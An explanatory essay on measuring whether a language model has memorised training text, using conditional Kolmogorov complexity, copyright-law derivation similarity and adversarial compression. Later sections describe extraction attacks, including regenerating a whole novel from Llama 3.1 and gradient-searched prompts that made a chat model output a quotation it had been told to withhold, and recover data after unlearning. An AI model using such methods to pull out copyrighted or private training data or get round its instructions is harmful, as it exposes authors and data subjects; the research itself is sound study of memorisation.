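# Conditional complexity as a test of whether a trained model has generalised or stored a copy

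## Description length, conditional complexity and copying

Algorithmic information theory measures information by the length of computer programs. The conditional complexity of a text x given a source y, written K(x|y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. The length of y is not counted. Researchers use this quantity to state precisely the question of whether a language model that outputs a paragraph from its training data produced it by generalising or by retrieving a stored copy.

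A model generalises when it produces or predicts a text from patterns that also hold for texts outside the training data. It regurgitates when it outputs a training text, verbatim or nearly so, and doing so depends on having stored it. The printed text can be the same in both cases. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a user can coerce a model into printing almost any string, and that a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having met the sum. A model can also infer facts. If the training documents state that one person is a student of another, and that the second is a professor at a certain university, a capable model can name the student's university although no document does. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe in *SoK* that a correct answer therefore doesn't show how the model arrived at it, and add that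 nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation. They do think reasoning is an unlikely explanation for long verbatim passages. That seems right for a page of a novel, but not for a page of digits that a model could generate from a rule.

Description length can distinguish the page of digits from the page of the novel. If every description of a text is long without the model's weights, but a short one exists given the weights, then the weights contain information about that text. It is harder to determine whether that information is a stored copy (detail specific to the one text, from which a short prompt or program can recover it) or general knowledge that happens to help.

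### The shortest program

The unconditional quantity K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define both quantities relative to a universal machine U, a fixed computer that can imitate every other computer when given a description of it:

K(x) = the smallest length of p such that U(p) = x

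K(x|y) = the smallest length of p such that U(y, p) = x

A string of ten thousand 1s has a tiny K, since a short loop prints it and the only information the loop needs is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. For a typical run of coin tosses, the shortest program is essentially "print" followed by the run.

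If y is x itself, the program only has to copy its input, and K(x|y) is a handful of bits. If y has nothing to do with x, reading it doesn't help, and K(x|y) is about K(x). Between these extremes, a program that produces the French translation of an English novel from the original has to specify the translator's choices but not the plot. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) quotes a remark on this case by Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theory's three founders. He said that probability suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply it to a novel, or to a translation relative to its original. Claude Shannon's older theory measures the average information in messages from a random source, whereas a question about copying concerns one text and one model, and it is hard to say what distribution either was drawn from.

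The saving from reading y is the shared information:

shared information = K(x) − K(x|y)

Grünwald and Vitányi's main definition uses the shortest program for y in place of y, which changes the result by at most a logarithmic term. Shared information is symmetric up to such a term, so y contains as much information about x as x does about y. A large value is therefore consistent with x being copied from y, y from x, or both from a third text, and only outside evidence, such as dates or training records, can distinguish these cases.

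*Information Distance* (2010) adds a second caution by distinguishing shared information from common information. Two strings have common information if a short program can compute some third string from either of them. Shared information can be large while common information is very low, so saving many bits does not guarantee that a definite string can be extracted from both. This caution applies in full to a model whose weights shorten a text's description by a third, but it loses its force when the saving is nearly total. If K(x|y) is close to zero, a short program can compute x itself from y, so y contains a copy of x.

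Both K(x) and K(x|y) depend on the choice of machine, but the effect is bounded. For example, a Java compiler can be written in LISP, so the shortest LISP program for any text is at most as long as the shortest Java program plus the compiler. The same holds in reverse. The two values of K(x) therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, called the machine constant, whatever the text. This constant hardly matters for a text as long as a book, but it can account for the entire value of K(x) for one as short as a phone number.

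Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, show that for any text and any model, one can invent a programming language in which the text counts as extracted from the model. They avoid this by requiring a standard language such as Python. Theorists usually drop the constant that bounds the effect of changing language, along with logarithmic terms. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, do so on the stated assumption that the differences of interest are too large for coding overheads to reverse. That assumption is safe for a chapter but doubtful for a 31-digit number, where a clever program might save 25 characters and a change of language might add thousands.

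A worse problem is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity is at least a million bits. The second program would need only the code for K, a search loop and the number one million, and the number takes about 40 bits to write in a self-delimiting form. If the code and loop took 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,040 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the code were longer, a large enough number in place of one million would give the same contradiction.

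Any compressor still gives an upper bound on K, because the compressed file plus the decompressor is a program for the text. No general method bounds K from below, which matters because shared information is a difference between two such quantities. If the available compressors miss a pattern and an investigator overestimates K(x) as a result, the investigator will attribute to the source information it didn't supply. Cohen and colleagues suggest running many well-known compressors and checking that every one leaves the text far longer than the program that recovers it from the model. They also show that such checks must sometimes fail if there are pseudorandom generators, which are algorithms that stretch a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Time-bounded complexity, which counts only programs that halt within a set number of steps, is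 computable but still impractical to check.

### From probabilities to code lengths

A language model provides probabilities rather than shortest programs. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability p(x) of the whole text x. A text with probability p(x) has a code about −log2 p(x) bits long, so each halving of the probability adds one bit.

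The standard method is arithmetic coding, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Language Modeling Is Compression* with the four-letter string AIXI. Their example model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the coder assigns it the stretch of the number line from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder assigns AI 0.6 of that stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the stretch. The coder then sends enough binary digits to identify a place inside the final stretch, in this case the seven digits 0101010. A receiver with the same model retraces the steps to recover the letters. Likely texts have wide stretches, which take few digits to locate. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) show that the code for every individual text x is at most −log2 p(x) + 2 bits long.

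A model that encodes a 20-token sentence at 3 bits a token gives each token a probability of about 1/8. The whole sentence takes 60 bits, and the model would generate it about once in a billion billion attempts. If a second model encodes the same sentence at 0.1 bits a token, each token has a probability of about 0.93, and the sentence takes 2 bits. The second model would generate it one time in four. It has 58 more bits of information about the sentence than the first model.

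Those 58 bits could have come from a stored copy, or from better general knowledge if the sentence is, say, a stock legal clause or the next line of a multiplication table. Training does not favour either source. As Delétang and colleagues explain, the usual training objective is equivalent to minimising the code length of the training data, and a model can shorten the code for a text by learning the pattern behind it or by storing it.

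Code length connects to conditional complexity through an inequality. Write θ for the model's weights. A program that reads θ for free, runs the model and decodes the arithmetic code will output x, so

K(x|θ) ≤ −log2 p(x) + 2 + c

where c is the length of the decoding program and does not depend on x. Morris and colleagues use the negative log probability as their working estimate of K(x|θ). The inequality makes it a ceiling, and the true value may be far lower. Mazor and colleagues prove that the gap can be severe if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which most cryptographers believe in). There are then sources of text that an efficient compressor shrinks to the theoretical limit, while every efficient next-token predictor wastes a number of bits that grows in proportion to the length. Hartmann and colleagues make a related point about experiments: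 a test based on what people can get out of a model misses whatever is in the weights but out of reach of known methods.

This inequality does not count the size of the weights, and including it can change the result greatly. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compressor gzip. When they included the weights, at two bytes per parameter, the figure rose to 1,408.9%. That total is the length of a two-part description, the model followed by the text encoded with it, and is the right measure for sending a file. The weights should be left out of the count when the aim is to find out what they contain about a text.

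### The terms from copyright law

The comparison between producing a work with a source and producing it without one also has roots in United States copyright law. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) restates this legal idea in terms of program lengths, comparing how much new material it takes to produce the later work with and without access to the original.

Four concepts from copyright law are enough here. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see the original; for a model, it means training on the work or on something derived from it. Substantial similarity is the degree of likeness that many courts require before they find copying, though Scheffler and colleagues report that courts have no agreed test for it. Independent creation means that two authors wrote the same work separately, in which case neither has infringed, however exact the match. Lastly,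 copyright protects expression, not ideas. Anyone may reuse a textbook's method or a story's premise, but not the particular form its author gave it.

In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the court allowed that similarities could be striking enough to establish access even where other evidence of access was weak. Description length gives a reason for this. Two people may well write the same four words by chance, but independently matching a thousand unpredictable words would require a coincidence of thousands of bits.

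Whether a model has stored a copy is still a separate question from whether anyone is liable. Scheffler and colleagues say that their measure should not decide infringement overall, since it leaves out fair use (the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying) and other factors. If a model holds a perfect copy of a poem whose copyright has expired, no one has a claim. A model may also retell a protected story in a new setting without reproducing a sentence, and Hartmann and colleagues list such retelling among the things that may infringe.

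### Five test texts

Any proposed test for copying has to cope with texts of very different kinds. Each of the following five defeats some simple rule.

- **"34" repeated 1,000 times.** Cohen and colleagues use this string of 2,000 characters, which a one-line program prints, to show that a short program with a long output need not involve any copy.
- **The value of 2 to the power 100.** Morris and colleagues chose this 31-digit number because a model may have seen it in training and may also be able to calculate it.
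- **A passage of a novel that occurs once in the training data.** It follows no rule that would generate its exact words.
- **A poem quoted on thousands of pages.** Its wording is as hard to derive from scratch as the novelist's, yet almost any large collection of text contains it.
- **A long pseudorandom string made from a short seed.** A short program for it exists, but someone who has only the string has no practical way to find that program.

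## Comparing the cost of a work with and without the original

Shared information, K(x) − K(x|y), stays the same if x and y are swapped, and it counts material that two authors could each have taken from somewhere else. In a copyright dispute, it matters which work came first, and some of the overlap is usually free for anyone to use. Scheffler and colleagues account for both in a measure they call derivation similarity.

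### The two programs

The measure needs an original work x, a later work y that may derive from it, and a body of background material, bg. The background holds whatever both sides may use at no cost, such as facts, ideas, public-domain works and the conventions of a genre. The plaintiff, who owns x, writes a program P that reads the background and x and prints y. The defendant writes a program R that must print the same y from the background alone. Each program has a cost:

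cost = length of the program in bits + log2 of the number of steps it runs

LK(y|bg) stands for the cost of the cheapest program that prints y from the background, and LK(y|bg, x) for the cost of the cheapest one that may also read x. (The L is for Leonid Levin, who introduced the charge for running time.) Then

derivation similarity = LK(y|bg) − LK(y|bg, x)

If x doesn't help produce y, the two complexities are equal and the score is zero. If y is x itself or a mechanical transformation of it, the complexity of y given x is almost zero, and the score is close to the whole of LK(y|bg). The score can't fall meaningfully below zero, because P doesn't have to use x.

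R may not read x, but the defendant may type passages of x into R as literal text, and those passages count in full towards R's length. A defendant who knows the original by heart therefore gains nothing from that knowledge, so nobody has to establish what the defendant remembered.

In practice nobody can find the shortest program for a text of any substantial length, so the score depends on the programs that the two parties submit. The length of each program is an upper bound on one of the two complexities. The plaintiff wants a large difference and so has a reason to make P short, while the defendant wants a small one and has a reason to make R short. No general method gives a lower bound on complexity, and the framework partly addresses this by leaving the search for a shorter program to the party with most to gain from finding it. It works less well when the parties are unevenly matched,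 because a defendant who can't afford a good programmer will end up with a higher score for the same work.

### A worked example

Suppose x is a 2,000-word essay, and y consists of 1,800 consecutive words from x followed by 200 new ones. Assume that the programs that produce y with and without x are both given a good compressor as background, and that it needs 10 bits for each word of new English text. Assume also that each program needs 500 bits of instructions and runs for about a million steps, which adds 20 bits.

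R contains all 2,000 words, which take 20,000 bits, plus another 520 bits, for a total of 20,520. P contains only the 200 new words, which take 2,000 bits. It also needs 11 bits each for the start and end positions of the copied block in x, plus its own 520 bits, for a total of 2,542. The derivation similarity is the difference, 17,978 bits, which equals the 1,800 copied words at 10 bits each minus the 22 bits that locate them.

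Small changes to the story move the score in different ways:

| Version of y | Cost of R | Cost of P | Derivation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 words copied, 200 new | 20,520 | 2,542 | 17,978 |
| The same, with 100 of the copied words replaced as a disguise | 20,520 | 4,642 | 15,878 |
| The same as the first, but 600 of the copied words are an old speech in the background | 14,560 | 2,542 | 12,018 |
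| The same as the first, with 100,000 more new words added | 1,020,520 | 1,002,542 | 17,978 |

P needs about 21 more bits for each disguised word, 11 to locate the change and 10 to specify the new word, so swapping synonyms lowers the score slowly. The old speech matters more because R can now copy those 600 words from the background with a pointer of perhaps 40 bits, which lowers the score by nearly 6,000 even though y is unchanged. The last row shows that the score measures how much the later author took, regardless of how much of the later work it makes up. The formula doesn't set how many bits are "substantial", so a court would still have to choose a threshold.

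### Why running time has a price

Scheffler and colleagues considered simpler measures and rejected them. Edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, misses copies that are trivially disguised. If every letter of a novel is replaced with the next letter of the alphabet, almost every character differs, yet a one-line program can undo the change. Edit distance also doesn't account for background information, so two independently drawn maps of the same coastline would look like copies.

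Mutual information, Shannon's measure of what one random source reveals about another, and plain Kolmogorov complexity both handle the shifted alphabet, but they ignore how much computation is needed. Scheffler and colleagues illustrate this with a published hash. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and websites often post one so that people can check a download. Suppose the hash of x is public, and so part of the background, and is long enough that only x matches it. In Shannon's terms, someone who knows the hash has no uncertainty left about x. In Kolmogorov's terms, a short program can print x by trying every possible text until one has the right hash. The search would take far too long to run in practice, but plain complexity measures only the program's length.

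Suppose x is a 500-word text that takes 5,000 bits to spell out, the hash is 6,000 bits long, and the defendant publishes x unchanged. An R that spells out the text takes 5,500 bits, including its machinery, and P takes 500, so the score is 5,000. The search program might take 1,000 bits. Under plain complexity, the defendant submits the search program as R instead, and the score for a verbatim copy falls to 500. When running time is also counted, searching about 2^5,000 candidates adds 5,000 bits. The search then takes 6,000 bits, more than the 5,500 for spelling out the text, so the score returns to 5,000.

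The logarithm is the right way to weigh running time against length, because with it a defendant can't lower the total by replacing text with a search for it. Guessing n unknown bits by brute force takes about 2^n steps, which adds n bits to the total, the same as writing them down.

The time charge also makes the cost computable in principle. A program that spells out y gives an upper bound on the cost, and only finitely many programs are short and fast enough to do better. For the essay above, checking them all could take around 2^20,520 steps, so the parties still have to rely on the programs they can think of.

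The score is right for some of the five test texts. R can print "34" a thousand times with a loop, or calculate 2 to the power 100, from a very short description, so both strings score near zero even if the defendant copied them from someone's page. The novel passage scores close to its full length. The much-quoted poem's score depends on its copyright. If the copyright has expired, the poem belongs in the background and scores zero. If it is still in force, the poem's presence on thousands of pages doesn't make it free to use.

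The pseudorandom string is a harder case. Suppose the plaintiff made a string of 96,000 bits from a secret 128-bit seed with a standard generator, and the defendant copied it. The optimal R contains the seed, runs the generator and finishes quickly, so derivation similarity as defined is at most a few hundred bits. But the defendant doesn't know the seed, so the R they can actually write contains all 96,000 bits, and the contest between the parties gives a score near 96,000. The contest's score is the sensible one, even though the contest is only supposed to approximate the definition.

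### A telephone directory and a jewelled bee

Scheffler and colleagues applied the framework to decided cases. The best known is *Feist*, a dispute over telephone directories. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway. It dropped the listings outside its area and hired people to check the 4,935 that remained, often adding a street address. Even so, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

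In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.*, O'Connor (1991), writing for the United States Supreme Court, had no doubt that Feist had taken Rural's listings, and added: "Not all copying, however, is copyright infringement." Names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody can own. A compiler can own an original selection or arrangement of facts, but Rural's alphabetical list of all its subscribers was not original.

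The framework reproduces this reasoning quite well. The facts go into the background, so R needs only a rule for selection (take everyone) and a rule for order (sort by surname), and both are tiny programs. Reading Rural's directory gives P no advantage, so the score is about zero. The short description of alphabetical order also gives some substance to O'Connor's remark that it is "practically inevitable". An arbitrary order of 1,309 entries takes about 11,700 bits to specify. If Rural had devised an unpredictable order and Feist had reproduced it, R would have needed those bits and P would not.

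The score of zero, however, depends on putting the facts in the background. At an illustrative 60 bits for a name, town and number, 1,309 listings come to 78,540 bits, so leaving them out of the background raises the score from zero to nearly 80,000 bits. Some lower courts had in effect left them out by applying the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, which required a second compiler to collect the facts independently. O'Connor's opinion rejected that doctrine. In the framework's terms, the two sides disagreed about what belongs in bg, and the formula works with either choice.

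The four planted entries fit less well because they aren't facts about anyone. A strict reading would keep them out of the background, so R would include perhaps 240 bits for them. That is overwhelming evidence that Feist copied, since the probability of inventing the same four entries by chance would be about 1 in 2^240. But it is a negligible amount of protected expression, and O'Connor counted the four along with the rest. A work can therefore have a low score even when there is conclusive proof of copying.

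Derivation similarity can also be high when neither work was copied. In O'Connor's example of independent creation, two poets who don't know of each other compose identical poems. Their derivation similarity is as high as it can be, because R has to spell out the whole poem while P can copy it. The formula has no term for access, so someone has to establish separately whether one poet had access to the other's work.

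In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corp. v. Kalpakian*, Browning (1971) applied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect an expression when there is essentially no other way to express the idea. Rosenthal, a jewellery company, made a successful gold bee pin with nineteen small white jewels on its back. The defendants sold a line of twenty or more jewelled bees, with between nine and thirty jewels each. Browning accepted that they had access to Rosenthal's pin and that the similarity was obvious, and he thought it unrealistic that they could have ignored the pin while designing their own. But their witnesses testified that the arrangement of the jewels simply followed from the size and form of the pin and the size of the stones. When the trial judge pressed Rosenthal's lawyer, he couldn't suggest an arrangement that would not infringe. The court found idea and expression inseparable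 and ruled for the defendants.

The program R takes the idea of a jewelled bee, the anatomy of bees and the available sizes of stone from the background, and works out where the jewels go. If there is only one sensible layout, access to Rosenthal's pin does not make the program P any shorter. If each of the nineteen jewels could have gone in any of 64 places, the layout would hold up to 114 bits, and a defendant who matched it exactly would have a high score to explain. Research into jewellery design could show whether the true figure is nearer 0 or 114, but nobody did it, and Scheffler and colleagues assume the figure is near zero.

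### How much the cases prove

Scheffler and colleagues work through six cases: *Feist*, *Kalpakian*, *Baker* (blank bookkeeping forms), *Southco* (part numbers for industrial fasteners), *Morrissey* (the rules of a sweepstake) and *Altai* (software). The scores for *Baker* and *Altai*, like the one for *Kalpakian*, rest on assumed values, and the score for *Feist* rests on classifying the listings as material that copyright doesn't cover. So in four of the six cases, the legal conclusion was one of the inputs, and the near-zero score followed from it.

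Browning acknowledged this kind of circularity. He suspected that in close cases, a court that labels something "idea" or "expression" may be stating its result rather than giving a reason for it. A framework that takes the court's labels as given will always agree with the court, so their agreement is weak evidence that the measure tracks anything beyond those labels. The framework may still be useful for laying out the argument, because each side has to say exactly what it is treating as free.

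No court in the six cases found that the work Scheffler and colleagues score was infringing, so a test that returned zero for every pair of works would have matched the courts all six times. The set would need some works that a court did find infringing to show that derivation similarity can distinguish copying from its absence.

*Metcalf v. Bochco*, the one case Scheffler and colleagues include that favours the plaintiff, doesn't fill the gap. Jerome and Laurie Metcalf had written a treatment and a screenplay about a county hospital in inner-city Los Angeles, and sued over the television series *City of Angels*. Kozinski (2002) listed many parallels. In both stories, a young surgeon who grew up near the hospital has to choose between private practice and the inner city, and grows attached to the hospital's administrator. In both, a Hispanic politician opposes the hospital's bid for reaccreditation.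 Kozinski agreed that each element was too generic to protect by itself, but held that the pattern could be protected, as a tune can be even though its individual notes can't.

Description length suits that argument. If each of twelve plot elements is a choice among eight equally likely options, each is worth 3 bits, and the probability of matching all twelve by chance is about 1 in 69 billion. That figure holds only if the choices are independent. Once a writer has settled on a struggling inner-city hospital, a doctor who is tempted to leave it is hardly an independent choice, and R could encode it in few bits. The Metcalfs had also taken their premise from two newspaper articles, so those articles belong in the background.

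Kozinski's ruling reversed a decision that had ended the case before trial and held that a jury should hear it, but did not find infringement. Kozinski also wrote that the defendants' concession of access "strengthened considerably" the plaintiffs' case, so access, which the formula leaves out, contributed to the ruling. The jury then found for the defendants. Patry (2006) reported in *bochco boffo*, a post on his copyright blog, that the Ninth Circuit had affirmed the verdict. Counting this case, the framework has seven pairs of works, and infringement was not established for any of them.

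The Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) offered a much better test, because it concerns two versions of one program, OSCAR, which Altai sold in competition with Computer Associates. The trial judge found that version 3.4 infringed and awarded $364,444, and Altai abandoned its appeal on that point. The judge found that the rewritten version, 3.5, was not substantially similar. Scheffler and colleagues score only the rewrite. Scoring both would keep the original, the defendant and the purpose of the software the same while the legal outcome changed. A high score for 3.4 and a low one for 3.5, both real programs, would be stronger evidence than the six cases together.

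### Limits of the measure

Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The most serious, as the cases have already shown, is that the parties have to agree on the background or a court has to impose one. Much of a copyright trial is an argument about what the background should be, so the framework organises the dispute but doesn't remove it.

A defendant can also game the score by splitting a work in two. The essay from the worked example is stored as a file of 96,000 bits. The defendant could generate 96,000 random bits and publish them as one work, then publish a second file that has a 0 wherever the essay and the random bits agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. Each file on its own is indistinguishable from coin tosses, and reading the essay doesn't help anyone produce either file on its own. Each therefore has a derivation similarity of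 about zero, even though anyone who has both can quickly rebuild the essay.

Scoring the two files as a single work defeats the trick. R needs 96,000 random bits plus the essay's 20,000 bits of content, while P needs only the random bits, so the difference is the full 20,000. Scoring the second file with the first as background gives the same difference. But an investigator has to know which files belong together, and the two might appear years apart under different names.

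The score is unreliable for large works because it is a small difference between two large numbers, each of which depends on how well someone compressed a text. In the last row of the table, R takes 1,020,520 bits and the score is 17,978. If the defendant finds a compressor that does 2% better and the plaintiff doesn't, R shrinks by about 20,400 bits and the score turns negative, even though y contains 1,800 stolen words. Letting each side reuse the other's compressor would help, since most of the improvement would then cancel out.

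The framework also covers only deterministic programs, which print the same y on every run, so its definition of cost does not apply to a program that prints y one time in four. This hardly matters in lawsuits over finished books, but it is a serious limitation for language models, which sample their output and may give a hundred different continuations of the same prompt.

### What has to change for a trained model

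The model's randomness is the easiest obstacle to deal with. Arithmetic coding turns a model into a deterministic program that prints y from about −log2 p(y) bits of input. Derivation similarity is then roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of y under a producer with access to the work and its probability under a producer without access. Near access-freeness (NAF) limits this log ratio to k bits.

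The larger difficulty is that derivation similarity depends only on y, x and the background, not on the model. If a chatbot prints a page of a novel word for word, the score is at its maximum whether the page came from the weights or the user had pasted it into the prompt. To measure what the weights contain, P must take the weights as input in place of the novel. We can then compare the page's complexity given the weights and the background with its complexity given the background alone.

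A test for storage also has to leave Rural's listings out of the background. Copyright law puts facts there because nobody may own them, but a model can store a fact as literally as a sentence. A model that printed the 1,309 listings on request, including the four invented ones, would almost certainly hold a stored copy, but its score would still be about zero if the listings were in the background.

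The time term is very small. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations for each token, so generating 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^13 operations, which adds 44 bits. Even a training run of 10^25 operations adds only 83 bits. This matters more for models than for books, because R may contain a short training script, train a language model from scratch on the background, and use it to compress y, all for 83 bits plus the length of the script. An ordinary compressor such as gzip is therefore a weak baseline for a trained model. The proper baseline is an equally capable model trained without access to the work, and somebody would have to assemble its training data.

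Finally, studies of models usually lack the contest between the parties. The researcher writes both programs, and there is no defendant with a reason to look for a shorter R.

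## Extracting a text from a model with a short program

An investigator who suspects that a model holds a copy of a text x can write a program that reads the model's weights θ and prints x. The length of this program is an upper bound on K(x|θ), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given θ. Whether the program is evidence of a stored copy depends on how its length compares with K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x without the model.

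### Prompts that prove nothing

The least informative program sends the model a prompt that contains x and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data. They used 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model reproduced both sets at the same rate. A prompt can also be much shorter than its output without showing that the model stored the output. Morris and colleagues give the example of telling the model to repeat "cat" 1,000 times.

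Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to an earlier definition, under which a text is extractable if some efficient program outputs it when given the model. Every text meets this definition, because the investigator can look at the text first and then choose a program that ignores the model and prints the text from its own code. Earlier researchers noticed this loophole and required the program to be shorter than the text. That rules out programs that contain the whole text verbatim, but a short program can still print "34" 1,000 times without using the model.

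Their own definition compares the program with the complexity of the text instead of its length. A program A extracts x from a model if A outputs x when given the model, and K(x) is far larger than |A|, the length of A. The quality of the extraction is

quality = 1 − |A| / K(x)

Suppose a 500-word passage takes 5,000 bits to describe on its own, and a 500-bit program recovers it from a model. The quality is 0.9, and at least 4,500 bits came from the weights. For the repeated "34", a loop that doesn't use the model is about as short as any program that does, so the quality is about zero. Saving 45 bits on a 50-bit phone number also gives a quality of 0.9, but a saving that small could disappear in a different programming language.

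Investigators usually accept near copies too. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace K(x) with the length of the shortest program that prints any acceptable output, and they require the program to succeed only two times in three. An attack's score then depends heavily on which outputs count as acceptable. Suppose x is a long string of random bits, and an attacker passes if at least one of two guesses matches x on at least half the bits. Random guesses pass about three times in four, which is more than the required rate, so the shortest acceptable program is tiny and no attack on any model can score well. If a guess must match three quarters of the bits, random guesses almost never pass, and a program without the model must have a length proportional to that of x.

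Of the other test texts, 2 to the power 100 scores about zero because a short calculation produces it. The passage from a novel and the much-quoted poem both score close to 1 if a short prompt recovers them. The definition fails on the pseudorandom string for the same reason as derivation similarity does. The secret seed makes K(x) small, so the quality is near zero or below even if a model stores all 96,000 bits verbatim.

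### Three attacks described as programs

Cohen and colleagues apply the definition to three published attacks. In an attack on the language model GPT-2, researchers generated many samples from short or empty prompts, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest by a score that combined the model's probability for each text with how well the compressor zlib could shrink it. A noticeable share of the top-ranked texts came from only a few training documents. The program here is the sampling and ranking code, which produces the whole list at once, so its length should be compared with the complexity of all the genuine training texts in the list, taken together.

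Another attack targeted Imagen, an image generator with 2 billion parameters. The researchers searched the training data for unusual images and gave the model their captions. Some of the resulting images closely approximated the originals. The program is little more than a caption, so the quality is very high.

The third attack used no prompt, and its target was a network that only labels pictures as vehicles or animals. The researchers set up an optimisation problem from the network's weights, and its solutions closely resembled many of the training pictures. This tends to work when the network has more parameters than there are numbers in the training set. The definition covers such cases because the program may read the weights in any way, so a network that outputs a single label can still be found to hold its training images.

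A successful extraction isn't always interesting. Cohen and colleagues expect a chatbot to print the Bible on request, because so many training documents contain it. They suggest counting only texts that appear at most k times in the training data. That limit is sensible for privacy, but it would exclude the Bible even though the weights hold a copy of it.

### The cost of an address

The request "Print the Bible" can be so short because it only has to say which text the user wants. If a model can reproduce N different texts, a program can pick out one of them with about log2 N bits, which is 20 bits for a million texts and 30 for a billion. The program also needs instructions for running the model and a few bits to say where to stop:

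|A| ≈ fixed instructions + log2 N + log2(length of x)

The program's length hardly grows with the length of the text, while K(x) for ordinary prose grows in proportion to it. The quality therefore approaches 1 for long stored texts. Short texts are much harder to judge, because the address and instructions may be as long as the text.

The difficulty of identifying a text may also affect how fast a model learns it. Alvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, found conditions in which models memorised random tokens faster than ordinary language, even though random tokens contain more information. The proposed explanation is that memorisation speed depends on how much of the preceding text a model has to combine to identify the right continuation. The evidence comes from synthetic data, and changing the difficulty of identification made no detectable difference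 in natural language, which is full of redundant cues.

A short program can extract a whole novel from a model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate the book 50 tokens at a time, feeding its output back as the next prompt. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their code inserted the next chapter heading. The result matched the 304-page book with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

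This program is roughly 49,000 bits long, while the book is about 770,000 bits (77,000 words at 10 bits each), which gives a quality of 0.94. The six-token seed, which is the address, takes only about 100 bits. The code is about 100 lines long, or 32,000 bits without compression at 40 characters a line. If 0.8% of the words are wrong, correcting about 600 of them at 27 bits each (17 for the position and 10 for the word) adds roughly 17,000 bits. This estimate treats the standard software that runs the model as part of the programming language. The researchers tried a handful of settings before the method worked, but specifying one of 16 settings adds only 4 bits.

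### Adversarial compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a practical test in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. Their adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output that text exactly when it always chooses its most probable next token. They count a training text as memorised if the ratio is above 1.

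Nobody can try every prompt, so the search program MiniPrompt starts with five random tokens and replaces them one at a time, using the model's gradients to choose replacements that make the target text more likely. If it finds a prompt that produces the target, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails after a set number of steps, it restarts with five more tokens. The prompts it finds can look like nonsense. For example, adding the two tokens "Iron imper" after the instruction "Give me a famous quote" made a Llama 2 chat model produce a particular 16-word quotation.

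The test is most useful when a model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show what it has stored. When Schwarzschild and colleagues told the chat model not to give famous quotes, it refused the plain request, but the search found a prompt of nearly the same length that still produced the quotation. They also trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on invented author profiles and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of this second training, the model couldn't complete any of the targeted answers exactly, but short prompts still recovered a considerable share of them.

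They tested the measure on Pythia, a family of open models. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 strings of random tokens, or for any of the sentences from Associated Press articles published after training ended. It found one for almost half of a set of famous quotations on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and for a smaller share of Wikipedia sentences from the training data.

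The result for random strings was almost guaranteed. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000 times as many strings of n tokens as prompts shorter than n tokens. At most about one random string in 50,000 can therefore be produced by a prompt shorter than itself, whatever the model has stored.

The news articles were a real test, but a ratio of 1 is too low a threshold for prose. A freely chosen token carries up to 15.6 bits, while a good model needs only about 3 bits to encode a token of ordinary English. Four prompt tokens can therefore hold as much information as a 20-token sentence, so a ratio of 5 is possible in principle for a sentence the model has never seen. MiniPrompt found no such short prompts for the news articles, but it is a crude search and the Pythia models are small.

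In 2026, Cooper and colleagues found such a case using Llama 2 13B. They first reproduced the success Schwarzschild and colleagues had reported with a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure then succeeded on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The test therefore can't show that the weights contain the Gretzky line, although they may well contain it.

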